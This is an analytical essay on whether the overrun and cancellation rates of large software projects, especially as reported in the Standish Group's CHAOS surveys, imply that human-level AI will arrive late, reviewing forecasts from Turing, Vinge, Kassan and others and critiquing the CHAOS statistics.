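# Do the failure rates of large software projects predict that human-level AI will be late?

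## The argument and its premises

Many large software projects cost more than planned, many finish late, and organisations abandon some before delivering anything. The usual source for how often this happens is the CHAOS reports, a series of surveys that the Standish Group, an American research firm, has published since 1994. Some people apply this record to human-level AI, meaning a system that does nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do (also called artificial general intelligence, AGI, or strong AI). They argue that such a system would be the largest software project in history, so people should expect it to run late or collapse, as large software projects do, and should distrust forecasts that it will arrive soon.

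### What the argument answers

The argument makes most sense as a reply to some well-known forecasts from the 1990s, which used the growth of computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extended the curve of computer speed to find the year it would reach that figure. The curve came from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computer hardware would match the human brain "in the 2020s". The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a bolder forecast in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), where he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023.

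A forecast based on hardware leaves out the software. Chips improved on a fairly regular schedule, but nobody had a comparable curve for the ability to write very large programs that work. Kassan (2006), in *A.I. Gone Awry*, an essay for *Skeptic* magazine, argued that even with unlimited computing power researchers wouldn't know what to run, because "there aren't any programs". Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, sketched a future in which nobody ever works out how to "do the software", though he still thought superhuman intelligence was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. If writing the program is the hard part, then the record of large software projects looks like the relevant evidence for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive.

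### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Software projects often overrun their estimates or end in cancellation.
2. The risk grows with the size of the project.
3. Human-level AI would be the largest software project ever.
4. A project to build it belongs in the class of software projects.
5. A forecast for a new project should start from the record of its class.

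*So a given project to build human-level AI will probably overrun or fail.*
6. If such projects overrun or fail, the technology comes late or never.

   *So human-level AI will come late or never.*

An overrun is the actual cost or time divided by the estimate, minus one. A system planned at $10 million that costs $15 million has a cost overrun of 50%. A schedule overrun of 100% means the work took twice as long as planned. A project is cancelled if its sponsor stops it before delivery. The CHAOS reports classify projects as successful (delivered as estimated), challenged (delivered, but late, over budget or with less than specified) or cancelled, which the 1994 report called "impaired".

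Examples for premise 1 are easy to find. The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's wrote off an automated supply-chain system and had to hire about 3,000 extra clerks to stock its shelves by hand, IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails* reported in 2005. *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025) put worldwide IT spending at $5.6 trillion, more than three times the 2005 figure after inflation, and found no marked improvement in success rates. The failure rates themselves are open to question, and the CHAOS figures in particular have serious critics.

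Overruns depend on the estimate as much as on the work. With double the estimate, the same project might come in under budget. Overruns therefore partly reflect optimistic planning, and they give a forecast only when combined with a planned schedule. If a laboratory plans for ten years and similar projects typically overrun by 100%, the forecast is twenty years. Vinge's thirty years was a prediction about the world rather than a project plan, so it isn't obvious that software overrun rates apply to it.

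The argument depends heavily on size. If small and large projects failed equally often, the size of a human-level AI project would not matter, and the forecast would be the same as for any other software project. Premise 2 implies that the largest project has the worst odds. But this step extrapolates to a project larger than any in the record, and no one has measured the effect of size at that scale. Size also needs a unit, such as lines of code, money or staff, and a project can be enormous by one measure and modest by another.

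The averages also need care, because software overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. The average overrun can therefore be very large even when a typical project does tolerably well. According to figures from a book by Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, and Dan Gardner, quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of IT projects overrun their budgets by more than 50%, and those projects overrun by 447% on average. This minority alone adds about 80 percentage points to the average overrun of all IT projects.

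Premise 4 is more open to question than it sounds. Most of the projects in the record produced hand-written systems, whose behaviour programmers specify in code or rules. The leading AI models are trained systems, whose behaviour comes mostly from numerical parameters that an optimisation program fits to data. One execution of that program, from start to finished model, is called a training run. Both kinds of system are software in the everyday sense, but the record of hand-written systems predicts how trained systems will fare only if both go wrong for similar reasons.

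Premise 6 extends a claim about one project to a whole technology. Showing that a project will probably fail is not enough to show that nobody will have the technology for a long time, because several organisations can attempt the same thing at once, and a cancelled project can leave behind work that the next one uses.

### Late, never, or unreliable

People who argue from the problems of past software projects tend to switch between three conclusions. The first is that human-level AI will arrive years or decades after the forecast date. The second is that the projects will collapse and the technology will never arrive. The third is that someone will finish building it, but it will be full of errors.

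Kassan moves from project failure to unreliable software within a few paragraphs. He puts the chance of completing a program large enough to simulate the brain at "effectively zero", and then estimates that the program would contain about 20 trillion errors. These are different worries, since the errors would affect users only if someone finished the program. Vinge's scenario also mixes the two. It includes projects so hopeless that their sponsors abandon them, and a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system that could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky.

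Only delay and failure are relevant to when human-level AI arrives. Unreliability concerns how well a finished system works, and a society can have a technology for decades before it has a dependable version. Early cars, for example, broke down constantly. But a system that makes too many errors to do the work as well as people is by definition not yet human-level AI, so that case counts as delay. The Sainsbury's system was somewhat similar, because the chain had its automation but still needed the clerks.

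Predicting delay also requires different evidence from predicting failure, namely overrun figures rather than cancellation rates. If every large software project were finished but took twice as long as estimated, that would support the prediction that human-level AI will be late, but not that it will never arrive.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Premise 5 comes from psychology. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information. In planning, this leads to what they called the planning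 fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their projects will take even after repeatedly missing their own schedules.

Part of the explanation is that small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if deliveries arrive on schedule, workers don't strike and the weather stays good. If there are ten such risks, each independent of the others and each with a 5% chance of happening, a planner who considers them one at a time will find each easy to dismiss. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

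The remedy that Kahneman and Tversky proposed was to ask how long such projects usually last. Later writers call this the outside view, and *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) includes in it both the average outcome of similar past ventures and the spread of outcomes around that average. Forecasting from the details of the case is the inside view. The set of past cases similar enough to use is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome in that class is its base rate. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

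1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Take the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

In a made-up example, a homeowner has a $30,000 quote for a kitchen renovation. For step 1, she finds twenty nearby households that have redone their kitchens. For step 2, she asks each of them how the final bill compared with the quote.

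| Outcome | Kitchens | Running share | Budget needed on a $30,000 quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or under the quote | 4 | 20% | $30,000 |
| Up to 20% over | 6 | 50% | $36,000 |
| 20% to 40% over | 5 | 75% | $42,000 |
| 40% to 100% over | 3 | 90% | $60,000 |
| Never finished | 2 | 100% | no budget was enough |

In step 3, she reads her own odds off the table, without inspecting her pipes. She has a 50% chance of finishing within a budget of $36,000 and a 75% chance of finishing within $42,000. There is a 10% chance that she ends up without a finished kitchen. Real homeowners may do worse than her neighbours. Fortune (2024) reported a survey in which more than three-quarters said their last project had gone over budget, and around 32% had stopped a renovation before it was finished because of unexpected costs.

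The homeowner's knowledge of her own contractor still counts, but for less than she might think. Kahneman and Tversky wanted the final estimate to fall between the class average and the forecaster's own estimate, and closer to the average when the outcome is harder to predict. The forecast is *m* + *r*(*e* − *m*), where *m* is the class average, *e* is the forecaster's own estimate, and *r* measures how well such estimates predict results, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the finished kitchens averaged 25% over, the homeowner expects no overrun, and *r* is only 0.2, her forecast is 25 + 0.2 × (0 − 25), an overrun of 20%.

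Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of seeing the problem first-hand, on a team that set out to write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members guessed that it would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared, and he recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, an overrun of 220% against even the longest guess. Schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert had known how similar teams had fared but hadn't thought to use that knowledge when he made his own guess.

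The practical version began in 2004, when the UK Department for Transport adopted uplifts, percentages that planners add to their estimates, which Flyvbjerg had worked out with the consultancy Cowi. Of the 172 completed road projects in the reference class, 80% had overrun by no more than 32%. A planner who estimates a motorway at £100 million and accepts a one in five risk of overrun should therefore budget £132 million, or £115 million if even odds are acceptable. The choice of class matters a great deal, since the uplift at even odds is 15% for a road and 40% for a railway. For a £4 billion rail project, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) puts the extra money at £1.6 billion for even odds and £2.7 billion for a one in ten risk.

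Flyvbjerg lets planners use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimated significantly better than their colleagues on past projects. This rule provides much of the support for premise 5. An AI developer who says "our project is different" is making a claim that planners usually make, and has the burden of proving it. Flyvbjerg also thinks that the overruns come from bias, because honest errors would scatter around zero and these don't. Some of the bias is optimism and some is strategic, because cities that compete for scarce public money have a reason to give low estimates. A forecaster who reads a date off a hardware curve may well be an optimist but isn't competing for public money, so only part of this explanation applies to AI forecasts.

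The method also has experimental support. Flyvbjerg cites a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. When the researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, the average expectation was 20% lower. This is decent evidence that outside information reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the method can predict when an unprecedented technology will arrive. Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the method, named the date of an effective cure for leukemia as a problem with little or no distributional information to use. They were more hopeful about cost overruns, which they thought comparable even across quite different technologies, because an overrun reflects how realistic the planning was. The argument about AI needs both kinds of forecast, since it goes from an intermediate conclusion about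 a project's overrun to a final conclusion about a date much like the leukemia one. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the right class is harder to choose when the technology is new, and that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent.

Flyvbjerg's collection has since grown from 258 projects to more than 16,000. In The Business Standard's *If Pixar can do it, so can you*, he compares a base rate to the odds at a casino. A gambler can rely on those odds because the next spin belongs to the same game as the last. But the British guidance of 2004 had no probability distribution for IT projects, only an uplift range of 10% to 200%, so step 2 of the procedure was missing for the class of projects that the argument about AI relies on.

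## Who has argued from failing software to late AI

No single author lays out all six premises, but several people have argued for some of them.

### The size of the program

People have worried that software would be the hard part of AI since research in the field began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

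Turing expected little trouble from the hardware. Parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for the imitation game, and engineers could already provide ten million. He called the remaining problem "mainly one of programming".

Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. He doesn't show the calculation, but 60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits comes to about 1.1 billion digits, close to the billion digits of storage. He probably solved for the number of workers, since the fifty years came from his forecast. The match is rough, and it assumes that the program fills the whole store and that nobody takes a day off. With 250 working days a year, sixty people would produce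 only 750 million digits.

As a project plan, it also has a familiar weakness. Turing noted that it works only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". If the workers threw away half of what they wrote, the job would need 120 people or a hundred years.

Turing didn't recommend the plan because he wanted a faster method. He observed that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the program short. He guessed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

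Turing thought the first child program probably wouldn't be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. Since a single reward or punishment conveys very little information, he also wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in some language. He taught one such machine a few things but didn't consider the experiment really successful.

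Sixty people who discover in year forty that their design is wrong may lose most of forty years' work, while an experimenter whose child program turns out badly loses one round of teaching. That could still be a large loss if teaching the program takes as long as raising a child.

Kassan also estimated the size of a program that would simulate the human brain, and got a far larger number. The cerebral cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each one needed the equivalent of a single line of code, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines and which he thought was probably the largest software product ever written. He argued that larger projects are more likely to fail, and so put the chance of success at "effectively zero". Among these authors he comes closest to the full argument, because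 he reasons from the program's size to the project's failure, and from that to the futility of the whole quest.

The calculation depends on counting one line per synapse. Kassan conceded that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data about each neuron and synapse, but he called the distinction between program and data "unimportant". The distinction matters a great deal for predicting whether a software project will fail, because programmers have to write the program but may not have to write the data. Filling a phone with photographs, for example, doesn't make it harder to program. In terms of Turing's notebook, Kassan counted everything written on the blank sheets during education as work for the programmers.

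Kassan's point about testing doesn't depend on the line count. Testers of ordinary software compare its behaviour with a detailed specification, and programmers fix whatever doesn't match. An artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, has no such specification. He thought that nobody could repair a network that misbehaved, because nobody could trace how its connections produced its behaviour. Turing had also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but he didn't regard this as a reason the machine would fail.

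Kassan also cited an actual AI project, Cyc, which began in 1984 and tried to give a computer common sense by having people type in a very large number of facts. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, predicted that it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001, and it didn't. R.V. Guha, formerly his main co-worker, said in 1995 that people generally viewed it as a failed project. Cyc is better evidence than the comparison with Windows because it was an attempt at AI with a schedule. But it is only one project, and its method was close to the one that Turing wanted to avoid. Kassan's opinion doesn't seem to have softened later. Kassan's review of a 2019 book about AI is titled *Ten Years Away …and Always Will Be*.

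### Why large programs break

If large software projects fail more often than small ones, the reason affects whether AI projects will fail too. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, proposed a reason. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples* (2003), he claimed, without giving figures, that giant software projects were becoming more expensive, falling further behind schedule as they grew, and being abandoned more often.

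Lanier blamed protocols, the agreed codes that the parts of a program use to exchange information. The meaning of a bit depends on its exact place in a sequence, so the sender and receiver have to follow the code perfectly. People can get all the protocols right in a small program, such as Lanier's example of Sketchpad, an influential graphics program that Ivan Sutherland wrote alone as a student in the 1960s. A large program has too many protocols for all of them to be perfect, and a small mistake can bring down the whole system. Lanier called this brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends".

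The essay doesn't apply any of this to human-level AI. Lanier (2000) had made that connection three years earlier in *One Half a Manifesto*, writing that humans had shown no evidence that they could write software that would start computers designing their own successors.

The remedy Lanier proposed in 2003 weakens the argument that AI will be late. He wanted to build large systems from small modules that recognise patterns in each other, as face-tracking software recognises a face. The tracker breaks a camera image into a list of local features and compares it with lists from known faces. The match needn't be perfect, so a speck of dirt on the lens does little harm. Lanier hoped this approach would allow bigger and more reliable programs, though he said he had not yet tested it. If he was right that large projects fail because of how people usually write software, a system built around pattern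 recognition might not fail in the same way.

In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It* (2007), the software tester James Bach criticised the idea of the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. He agreed that an interesting artificial intelligence would probably have to organise itself out of many neuron-like parts instead of being written line by line, but he expected growing one to be a buggy process too. He pointed out that evolution builds intelligence this way, and that evolution is slow and its products are full of defects.

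Bach predicted that AI would run into a "Complexity Barrier". He argued that technology breaks down more often as it becomes more complex, and that the resources needed to keep it working would eventually approach infinity. In support, he said that a program able to take over from humanity would need an even more capable program to debug it, which would need another, and so on.

The regress isn't convincing, because a checker can be much simpler than the thing it checks. For example, a spell-checker can find mistakes in a novel without being able to write one. Bach also had no measurements to show that the cost of reliability rises without limit. His point about evolution is more useful, since it is a reason to expect trouble even from systems that nobody writes by hand. When readers commented on the post, he took a milder position, hoping that reliability problems would slow the Singularity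 and give people time to adjust. That is a prediction of delay, whereas an infinite cost would prevent the Singularity altogether.

### Failing software and the end of Moore's law

Vinge (2005) described the most detailed future in which software failure stops AI, but as a scenario rather than a forecast. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he advised computing professionals to work out several credible futures instead of trusting a single projection, and he gave four. In "Legacy Software Forever", the growth of computing power levels off, possibly because programmers can't manage complexity above a certain limit. Enormous project failures are one of the symptoms.

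He also suggested a half-joking rule to set against Moore's law. It says that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware:

*S* = *k* log *H*

Here *S* is the effectiveness of software, *H* is that of hardware, and *k* is a constant. If hardware becomes a thousand times better, and then a thousand times better again, each step improves the software by the same amount, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear progress in software. If the rule were true, a forecast based on hardware growth would be far too early even if nobody ever cancelled a project. Vinge had no data for the rule. Vinge (2005) used it again in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, this time putting failing large software projects first among the symptoms.

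By 2007 Vinge had expanded the idea into a scenario he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". In his slides, projects designed to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Customers then have less reason to buy advanced chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers improve them more slowly. Moore's law ends, although chips may not have reached any physical limit. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it depends on new generations of computers. By the time it is clear that strong AI isn't coming, most people aren't surprised.

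Vinge's scenario goes further than the argument from overruns, because in it software problems also stop computers from improving. Forecasters who rely on hardware therefore can't answer it, as they can the argument from overruns, by saying that software will catch up as computers improve. If the scenario is right, demand for advanced hardware should fall, which people can check.

The slides name no failed projects. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, published a summary of Vinge's argument which says that billion-dollar systems had already failed to run at the FBI, at the IRS (the American tax authority) and in air traffic control. It is unclear from the summary whether Vinge gave these examples himself. The examples show that very large projects sometimes fail, but not how often.

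In all three talks Vinge still thought the opposite outcome more likely. His 1993 forecast already allowed for some software trouble, so correcting its date for such trouble could count some of it twice. He expected many false starts in writing the software, so he thought intelligent machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

The first symptom in the 2007 list is that software creation remains the job of software engineers. In the USENIX talk, Vinge describes programming as turning into something more like evolution or teaching as the world approaches the Singularity. So in his failure scenario people go on writing software much as they did in 2007, and the alternative he describes resembles Turing's child program.

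### Whether a short program exists

An online discussion of OpenCog, a project to build human-level AI, led to a more careful version of the claim about size. In *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, Kruel asked the AI researcher Ben Goertzel which charity he would choose if he had to give away $100,000. Goertzel chose OpenCog, which he had co-founded. Readers then argued about whether the project could work.

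One critic, who claimed to know software in general but not much about AI, compared building OpenCog to building an airplane with Neolithic tools. He thought ordinary software methods were too brittle for a project of such size and complexity. He said OpenCog could succeed only if some program for human-level AI was simple enough to write with existing software technology, and if the people running the project had the right idea of how to build it. He thought both were unlikely, especially the second.

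Another reader objected to the comparison. People know that stone tools can't make an airplane because they understand both, the reader argued, but they don't understand how to design human-level AI, so they can't be confident about which tools it requires. The critic then tried a different comparison, with someone who announces a search for a simple proof of a famous unsolved math problem. Such a proof might exist, but the long history of failed attempts would justify doubt.

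The second comparison is a different argument, because a shortage of ideas, though a serious obstacle, isn't why most software projects run late. Sainsbury's knew what its supply-chain system was supposed to do and still couldn't get it to work. If the main obstacle to human-level AI is that nobody knows how to build it, a forecaster can learn very little from projects like that one about when someone will find out.

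The developers of OpenCog replied that their design needed no major conceptual breakthrough. One of them thought it would probably take no more than about twenty years with enough money, and the project had a dated roadmap. The planning fallacy is a good reason to distrust such estimates from inside a project. But the critic couldn't show that the necessary program was large. His first condition leaves this open, while Kassan assumed an answer. Another reader of Kruel's post went further and suggested that nobody might need much insight. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything, the reader argued, so hard work with machine learning might be enough.

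### Replies in defence of software

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent forecaster of the Singularity, answered Lanier's 2000 manifesto on Edge. He denied that complex software has to be brittle, citing programs that land airplanes or monitor patients in critical care, which he said very rarely break down. He also denied that software had stopped improving, and invited Lanier to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old personal computer. He attributed any remaining slowness to users' demands for more functions, which used up each gain in speed.

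These examples prove that people can build complex, reliable software, but they don't show how often people succeed, because Kurzweil picked finished systems, which leaves out abandoned projects. His point about old computers is stronger because it compares what users could do at two dates, but better word processors are weak evidence about a program that does nearly all human intellectual work.

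Kurzweil expected engineers to get that program by reverse engineering the brain, which means working out its methods and copying them, rather than by writing it from scratch. That would avoid Kassan's line count if the brain's methods turned out to be much simpler than its wiring. It would also make the date depend on neuroscience. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that neuroscience faces a "complexity brake", because each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one.

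In *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity*, the futurist David Wood (2010) responded to the objection that all software is buggy. He argued that quality depends on what users will accept. Companies ship desktop programs with faults because people put up with them, but engineers can reach much higher standards for critical systems. He cited a Microsoft research project, coincidentally named Singularity, that ran each program in its own sealed compartment so that it couldn't interfere with the memory of the others. He also argued that defects don't rule out intelligence, since human brains have plenty of them, and that designers can make an AI system tolerate faults.

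A reader named Paul Beardow replied that containing errors isn't the same as removing them. An AI system that lost a connection might keep running but give wrong answers, and he wondered whether anyone would trust it. Wood didn't answer him directly, but told another reader that he expected AI systems to find and repair their own bugs. Each repair would make the system better at finding harder bugs, and its intelligence might jump in a single afternoon. Bach's regress assumes the opposite, that a debugger has to be more capable than the program it debugs, and neither Bach nor Wood had evidence from a working system.

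Wood argues well against the claim that bugs make human-level AI impossible, but his case is weaker against the claim that bugs will make it late, because he admits that highly reliable software is harder to create, and harder work usually takes longer.

### The missing percentages

These authors rely on the idea that software projects often fail, but none states a failure rate in making the case. Lanier says failures are increasing but not from what level. Kassan supports his claim about size with a footnote but gives no percentage. None starts from a reference class, the method Flyvbjerg recommends.

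None of them applies the CHAOS percentages to AI either. Combining those figures with the arguments of Kassan and the others is a reconstruction that puts the argument in its strongest numerical form. It replaces a general impression that software goes wrong with a failure rate that the Standish Group claims to have measured. It also moderates the conclusion. Kassan got a probability of practically zero by extrapolating to a program 25 million times longer than Windows, whereas a base rate from real projects would leave a new one some chance of success. How much depends on whether the Standish Group's figures are sound.

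## The CHAOS reports and their critics

The CHAOS research began while the Standish Group was tracking the market for middleware, software that connects other programs. The firm noticed that companies with development packages were buying fewer licences than expected to run the finished systems. When it asked why, customers said their projects weren't getting done. Jim Johnson, who founded the Standish Group, told this story to Hartmann in *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group* and recalled that customers seemed to be cancelling about 40% of their projects.

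The firm followed this up with a survey in 1994. According to the Standish Group's *Chaos Report*, 365 IT executives took part, representing 8,380 applications, and another 41 joined focus groups. The firm classed 16.2% of the projects as successful, 52.7% as challenged and 31.1% as cancelled. It put the average cost overrun at 189% and the average schedule overrun at 222%.

People often add the challenged and cancelled projects together to get a "failure rate" of 84%. Johnson told Hartmann that this was misleading, because a project that runs $1 million over budget may still be worth more than it cost. The combined figure is also misleading as evidence about AI, since a challenged project ends with a working system.

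### The later editions

The Standish Group has repeated the survey many times. In the table below, the outcomes for 1996 and 1998 come from the Standish Group (1999), those for 2002 to 2010 from its *CHAOS Manifesto* (2011), and those for 2011 to 2015 from its *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015). The cost overruns for 1996 to 2000 appear in Jørgensen and Moløkken's critical review, *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, and the schedule overrun for 2000 appears in a Standish Group paper. Varajão and Trigo quote the outcomes for 2020 in *Assessing IT Project Success*. Where a cell has two numbers, the second uses a definition of success that Standish introduced in 2015.

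| Year | Successful | Challenged | Cancelled or failed | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16% | 53% | 31% | 189% | 222% |
| 1996 | 27% | 33% | 40% | 142% | – |
| 1998 | 26% | 46% | 28% | 69% | – |
| 2000 | – | – | – | 45% | 63% |
| 2002 | 34% | 51% | 15% | 43% | 82% |
| 2004 | 29% | 53% | 18% | 56% | 84% |
| 2006 | 35% | 46% | 19% | 47% | 72% |
| 2008 | 32% | 44% | 24% | 54% | 79% |
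| 2010 | 37% | 42% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| 2011 | 39% / 29% | 39% / 49% | 22% | – | – |
| 2012 | 37% / 27% | 46% / 56% | 17% | – | – |
| 2013 | 41% / 31% | 40% / 50% | 19% | – | – |
| 2014 | 36% / 28% | 47% / 55% | 17% | – | – |
| 2015 | 36% / 29% | 45% / 52% | 19% | – | – |
| 2020 | 31% | 50% | 19% | – | – |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the definitions changed. In 1994 a challenged project was over budget, late *and* short of features. Taken literally, this left no category for a project that missed only one of those targets. By 2010 the Standish Group had changed the wording to "and/or". It also counted a project as failed if an organisation finished the system but never used it, so the 2010 failures include some projects that had produced working software.

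The Standish Group originally counted a project as successful only if it delivered every feature in the specification. It later relaxed this to "a good number" of them, and in 2015 it replaced the features requirement with customer satisfaction, arguing that the goals of nearly every project shift along the way and that users ignore most features anyway. The new definition lowered the 2015 success rate from 36% to 29%, because some projects had met all their targets and still disappointed the customer.

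Oddly, nearly every project in the 2015 edition that met the hardest of the three old targets (time, budget and features) also met the other two. Only 40% of the projects from 2011 to 2015 met the hardest target, and about 38% met all three. This could happen if one kind of trouble usually brings the others with it, or if respondents formed a general impression of each project and then answered to match it.

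The latest edition is *CHAOS 2020: Beyond Infinity*, according to Dominguez. Its results are close to those for 2011 under the new definition, so the success rate hardly changed in nine years. Johnson had already conceded in 2016 that there had been "very little improvement" in recent years (Johnson and Mulder, *CHAOS Chronicles, focusing on failures and possible improvements in IT projects*).

### Large companies and large projects

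Supporting the claim that risk grows with size requires figures sorted by project size, but the 1994 report sorted them by company revenue. The Standish Group's figures for the three revenue groups were as follows.

| Company's yearly revenue | Average project cost | Successful | Challenged | Cancelled | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $500 million | $2.3 million | 9% | 61.5% | 29.5% | 178% |
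| $200 million to $500 million | $1.3 million | 16.2% | 46.7% | 37.1% | 182% |
| $100 million to $200 million | $0.4 million | 28% | 50.4% | 21.6% | 214% |

Only the success rate got steadily worse as company size increased. Cancellations were most common in medium-sized companies, and the smallest companies had the worst cost overruns, though their projects were the cheapest. Using company size as a stand-in for project size would therefore imply that bigger projects stay closer to their budgets. Five years later, the Standish Group reported no correlation between a company's size and its success rate.

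Sorting projects by cost gives a much clearer result. In the 1998 data, 55% of projects under $750,000 succeeded. The rate fell with each higher cost band, reaching 8% for projects between $6 million and $10 million, and no project above $10 million succeeded. By 2006, the success rate for projects above $10 million had risen to 3%. In a remark quoted in *One more study, the same old facts* (2007), Johnson guessed that those few had succeeded because "they overestimated their budget", rather than because anyone had managed them well.

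In the 2015 edition, the Standish Group classed 61% of small projects as successful and 7% as failed. It classed 6% of "grand" projects, its largest size category, as successful, 51% as challenged and 43% as failed.

This is the best support in the CHAOS reports for the argument about AI, but it's weaker than it looks from the success rates. Of the grand projects, 57% delivered a system that somebody used, even though their 6% success rate sounds close to Kassan's "effectively zero". If these figures applied to an AI project, it would almost certainly miss a target but have a somewhat better than even chance of delivering something.

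The figures also don't break projects down by size at the scale relevant to the argument. In the 2011 guidelines, the Standish Group put every project with more than $10 million of labour in its top class. A $10 billion project would be a thousand times larger than the smallest project in that class, and the published figures don't show whether failures keep rising with size within it.

How people organise the work seems to matter as well. In a waterfall project, the team settles the requirements first and then designs, writes and tests the whole system in sequence, whereas an agile team delivers working pieces in short cycles. In the 2015 data, 42% of large waterfall projects failed, compared with 23% of large agile ones. Johnson and Mulder combined several such factors. A team of up to six skilled people, using agile methods for six months or less under a capable sponsor, had a 1% chance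 of failure. A waterfall project with hundreds of moderately or poorly skilled staff and a weak sponsor had a 64% chance.

These comparisons don't show that size or method caused the difference, since organisations may choose waterfall for their most difficult work. The Standish Group also sells a service that splits large projects into small ones, so it has a commercial interest in finding that small projects do better. The finding may still be right, but that interest is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

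### What "189%" means

The 1994 cost overrun figure became one of the most widely quoted numbers in the industry. Jørgensen and Moløkken had used it uncritically in their own work before their 2006 review. They came across a project that had cost about two and a half times its estimate. Its reviewers thought this wasn't so bad because the reported industry average was worse. They also found a consultancy that had used the figure to place itself among elite software developers.

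When they looked for a definition of "cost overrun", they couldn't find one. They found three descriptions that don't agree:

- Challenged projects overran their estimates by 189%.
- Challenged and cancelled projects together overran by 189% on average.
- Challenged projects cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%.

Including cancelled projects is strange, because a project that stops halfway may have spent only half its budget, and Standish didn't explain how it would calculate the overrun. The difference between "by 189%" and "189% of" is larger still. A project estimated at $10 billion would cost $28.9 billion if it overran by 189%, but $18.9 billion if its final cost were 189% of the estimate.

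Jørgensen and Moløkken randomly sampled 50 web documents that quoted the figure. Half described a 189% overrun, while the other half described an 89% overrun, either in those words or as 189% of the original estimate. Most of the documents also applied the number to 53% of projects without mentioning that these were only the challenged ones.

The 1994 report has enough data to test the two readings, because the Standish Group published the share of challenged and cancelled projects that fell in each band of overrun.

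| Overrun | Share of projects, by cost | Share of projects, by schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 15.5% | 13.9% |
| 21% to 50% | 31.5% | 18.3% |
| 51% to 100% | 29.6% | 20.0% |
| 101% to 200% | 10.2% | 35.5% |
| 201% to 400% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Over 400% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average cost overrun from these bands and got a figure close to 89%. A rough version of the sum takes the middle of each band, and 400% for the top one:

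0.155 × 10 + 0.315 × 35 + 0.296 × 75 + 0.102 × 150 + 0.088 × 300 + 0.044 × 400 ≈ 94

For the average overrun to reach 189%, the 4.4% of projects in the top band would have to overrun by more than 2,500% on average, or cost over 26 times their estimates. Software overruns have a fat tail, but an average that high would be extraordinary even for the worst projects.

Standish's wording supports the lower figure. It wrote that almost a third of the projects had cost overruns of 150% to 200%, but its table lists 29.6% of them between 51% and 100%. The numbers match only if the overrun includes the original estimate, so that a project costing 150% of its estimate has an "overrun" of 150%. The schedule figures have the same error. Standish wrote that over a third of projects had time overruns of 200% to 300%, but the table lists 35.5% between 101% and 200%. The reported average schedule overrun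 of 222% was therefore probably 122%, and the table's bands give an average of about 114%.

The schedule figure matters more than the cost figure for predicting when AI will arrive. A ten-year plan with a 222% overrun takes about 32 years, while one with a 122% overrun takes about 22.

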